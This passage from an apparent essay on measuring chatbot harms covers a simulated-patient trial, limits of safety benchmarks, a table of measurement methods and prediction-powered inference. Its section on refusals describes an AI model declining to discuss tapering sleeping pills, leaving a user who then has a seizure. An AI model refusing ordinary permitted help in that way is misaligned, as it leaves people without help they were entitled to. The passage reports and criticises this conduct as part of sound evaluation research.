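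Simulated patients did better than real participants and varied less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Where simulated accuracy was 10 points higher, real participants' accuracy was only 2 to 3 points higher for choosing the course of action and no higher for identifying conditions. The simulated patient was a language model with the whole scenario in its prompt, and it probably described its symptoms more fully than people do. Developers who use simulated users to test for self-harm or emotional reliance may have the same problem.

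#### How far the result reaches

The gap in naming conditions may look larger than it is. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing a course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of five options. On that task, the models alone scored at least about 12 points higher than people using them.

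Nobody in the trial was ill, and participants received £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic and describe it worse. The trial ran in autumn 2024 with models that are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it's unclear whether people using them would do better.

The trial also measured decisions, which are only one step closer to harm than outputs. Choosing to stay at home with a dangerous headache is still a proxy for the harm that could follow. And because the trial tested only three models, it can't show whether users would make better decisions if a developer raised its model's score.

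### When to act on a score alone

For some harms, such as deaths from a nerve agent that a novice made with a model's guidance, a developer can't wait to measure outcomes. Such an event may also be so rare that years of safe use would prove little. The developer has to rely on an output test that nobody has validated against outcomes, because validating it would require the disaster. The argument for relying on the test is that a person who can't make the weapon without instructions won't make it if no model supplies them.

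This argument supports a separate test for each grave harm, but not the general pass rates that most benchmarks report. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% mainly or only report the share of outputs that pass or fail, and just 36 distinguish between levels of severity. Developers could raise a model's pass rate by fixing a hundred rude replies, even if the model still gave out a dangerous recipe.

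Scores are also useful when measuring outcomes is possible but slow. CAST's surrogate misled doctors because they relied on it to prescribe the drugs. Fleming and DeMets accept surrogates in early trials, where researchers use them to decide whether a drug deserves a larger trial that counts real outcomes. Similarly, a developer could immediately hold back a version with a poor score, and release one with a good score to a small random group whose outcomes it measures. The developer could still mistakenly hold back a version that would have helped people. OpenAI's August 2026 test showed lower compliance on self-harm, but its online experiments showed no rise in bad responses.

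The main argument against relying on output scores is that they cover only what somebody thought to forbid. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks test only risks that researchers had defined in advance. Safety policies don't usually forbid a chatbot from giving students answers, but an exam in the Turkish study showed that students had learned less maths after practising with a chatbot that did this.

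Measuring outcomes can also detect harm from a refusal. Suppose a man asks how to come off his sleeping pills gradually, and the model declines to discuss doses and tells him to see a doctor. He can't get an appointment for a month, stops taking the pills overnight and has a seizure. A grader that rewards refusals would still mark the conversation as a success. Akpinar and colleagues warn that suppressing content outright can push users to less restrictive services, and sometimes reproduces the harm it was meant to prevent. A model that refuses dangerous requests may also fail to notice danger elsewhere. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* describes tests in which models trained to refuse often failed to spot factual errors in clinical documents.

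User satisfaction ratings can't stand in for measured outcomes, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the Claude conversations with the most potential to distort their beliefs. Researchers need to measure what happened to the user, such as a hospital stay or a failed exam.

### The methods side by side

The entries for the rarest visible harm are rough orders of magnitude based on the studies and calculations in earlier sections.

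| Method | Link of the chain observed | Counterfactual | Denominator | Rarest harm visible | Time | Cost | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | Request and output | Another version's outputs | Test prompts or sampled traffic | Anything testers can provoke, but only as harm potential | Hours to days | Low | Anyone with access to the model |
| Conversation logs | Request, output and whatever the user types later | None, unless the company randomizes versions | Conversations or users | About 1 in 10,000 conversations, if users mention it | Days | About $50 per 100,000 conversations with Clio | Developers, or outsiders with public or donated logs |
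| Surveys and panels | Beliefs, behaviour and outcomes, as reported | Lighter users or non-users, with confounding | People surveyed | About 3 in 1,000, with 1,000 people | Weeks to a year or more | Moderate | Universities, developers, public bodies |
| Randomized field studies | Behaviour and outcomes | People randomly given another version or no model | Participants | About 2 in 100 with 2,300 people, if the model doubles the risk | Weeks to months, longer for slow harms | High, except for A/B tests on data already collected | Developers, or researchers with a school, clinic or company |
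| Incident reports | An outcome that somebody linked to a model | An editor's judgement | None | A single case | Days to months after the event | Low | Volunteers, journalists, regulators |
| Medical, court and crime records | A recorded outcome, sometimes with a transcript | People without the harm, in a case-control study | Patients or residents, but rarely chatbot users | A single case, or about 1 in 10,000 a year with national records | Months to years | Moderate to high | Hospitals, police, courts, researchers with permission |

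Methods with a good counterfactual need many participants, and those that can detect a single case usually can't measure how common such cases are.

### Correcting scores with a small follow-up

When outcomes are much harder to measure than scores, a developer can score everyone, measure outcomes for a small random sample, and use the average difference between score and outcome in that sample to correct the overall average score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this into a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, for datasets with many machine predictions but few trusted measurements.

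In an invented example, a company runs a classifier on the conversations of 101,000 users, which flags users it predicts have come to some defined harm. The company picks 1,000 of them at random and finds out what happened to each. Among the other 100,000, the classifier flags 2.0%. Among the 1,000, it flags 2.1%, but 3.0% were harmed, so its predictions were too low by 0.9 percentage points. The corrected estimate is

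2.0% − (2.1% − 3.0%) = 2.9%

In general, the estimate is

(average prediction for the N people without follow-up) − (average of prediction minus outcome for the n people with follow-up)

The score doesn't have to be a valid surrogate. Even if the classifier is badly biased, the follow-up measures the bias and the formula removes it from the result.

The follow-up alone would have given an estimate of 3.0%, so the gain is in precision. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate is

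± 1.96 × √(s² / n + s_f² / N)

Here s² is the variance of the classifier's errors (prediction minus outcome) and s_f² is the variance of its predictions. If 18 of the 21 people the classifier flagged in the follow-up group were among the 30 who were harmed, the corrected estimate is 2.9%, give or take 0.8 points, while the follow-up alone gives 3.0%, give or take 1.1 points. Without the classifier, the company would have to follow up about 1,900 people instead of 1,000 to reach the same precision as the corrected estimate.

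A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. If only three of the 21 flagged people had been harmed, the corrected estimate would have a margin of 1.3 points, wider than without the classifier. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the method that avoids this by multiplying every prediction by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 removes the predictions from it. With a well-chosen weight, about 0.1 in this case, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the follow-up alone.

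#### What has to hold

The company has to choose the 1,000 people at random and learn what happened to nearly all of them. Suppose only half of the 30 harmed people answer, because the rest are ill or ashamed, while 80% of the others do. Then about 1.9% of those who answer were harmed. The correction raises this to about 2.5%, because the missing people include many whom the classifier flagged, but the estimate is still too low. Following up only people who agree to share their records causes the same problem. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes an example from economics. Researchers had employers' reports of earnings only for people who had disclosed their social security numbers, and used household-reported income as a surrogate for the rest.

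The follow-up also has to measure harm accurately, because the method treats the follow-up's results as the truth. If people blame the chatbot for problems they would have had anyway, or don't realize that its advice made them ill, the corrected estimate will contain the same errors. A hospital record would be better evidence of a stomach bleed than a questionnaire answer.

The basic method assumes that both groups come from the same population and that nobody has used the 1,000 outcomes to build or adjust the classifier. If the company tuned the classifier to match those outcomes, its errors would look smaller than they are among everyone else. The company also can't safely use follow-up data from March to correct predictions for a model released in June, because the classifier may make different mistakes on the new model's replies. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to certain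 kinds of difference between the groups, but the company would have to know how the groups differ.

Rare harms remain difficult to estimate. If one user in 10,000 is harmed, a follow-up of 1,000 people will find no cases about nine times out of ten. The formula then gives an estimate near or below zero, however many people the classifier flagged. Following up only the flagged users would cost less per case found, but in the example it would miss the 12 harmed people whom the classifier hadn't flagged. Linked hospital records would let the company follow up many more people at a lower cost per person.

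The 2.9% is the share of users who were harmed, including those who would have been harmed without the model. To estimate the model's effect, the company could randomly assign users to two versions, follow up a random sample from each group, correct each group's scores separately and subtract one estimate from the other. This would work even if the new version improved scores without helping users, because the follow-up in each group would measure the error in that group's scores. However, it would require following up more people. With 1,000 followed up in each group and a classifier as good as the one in the example, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.1 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 0.4 percentage points would require following up at least 8,000 people in each group.
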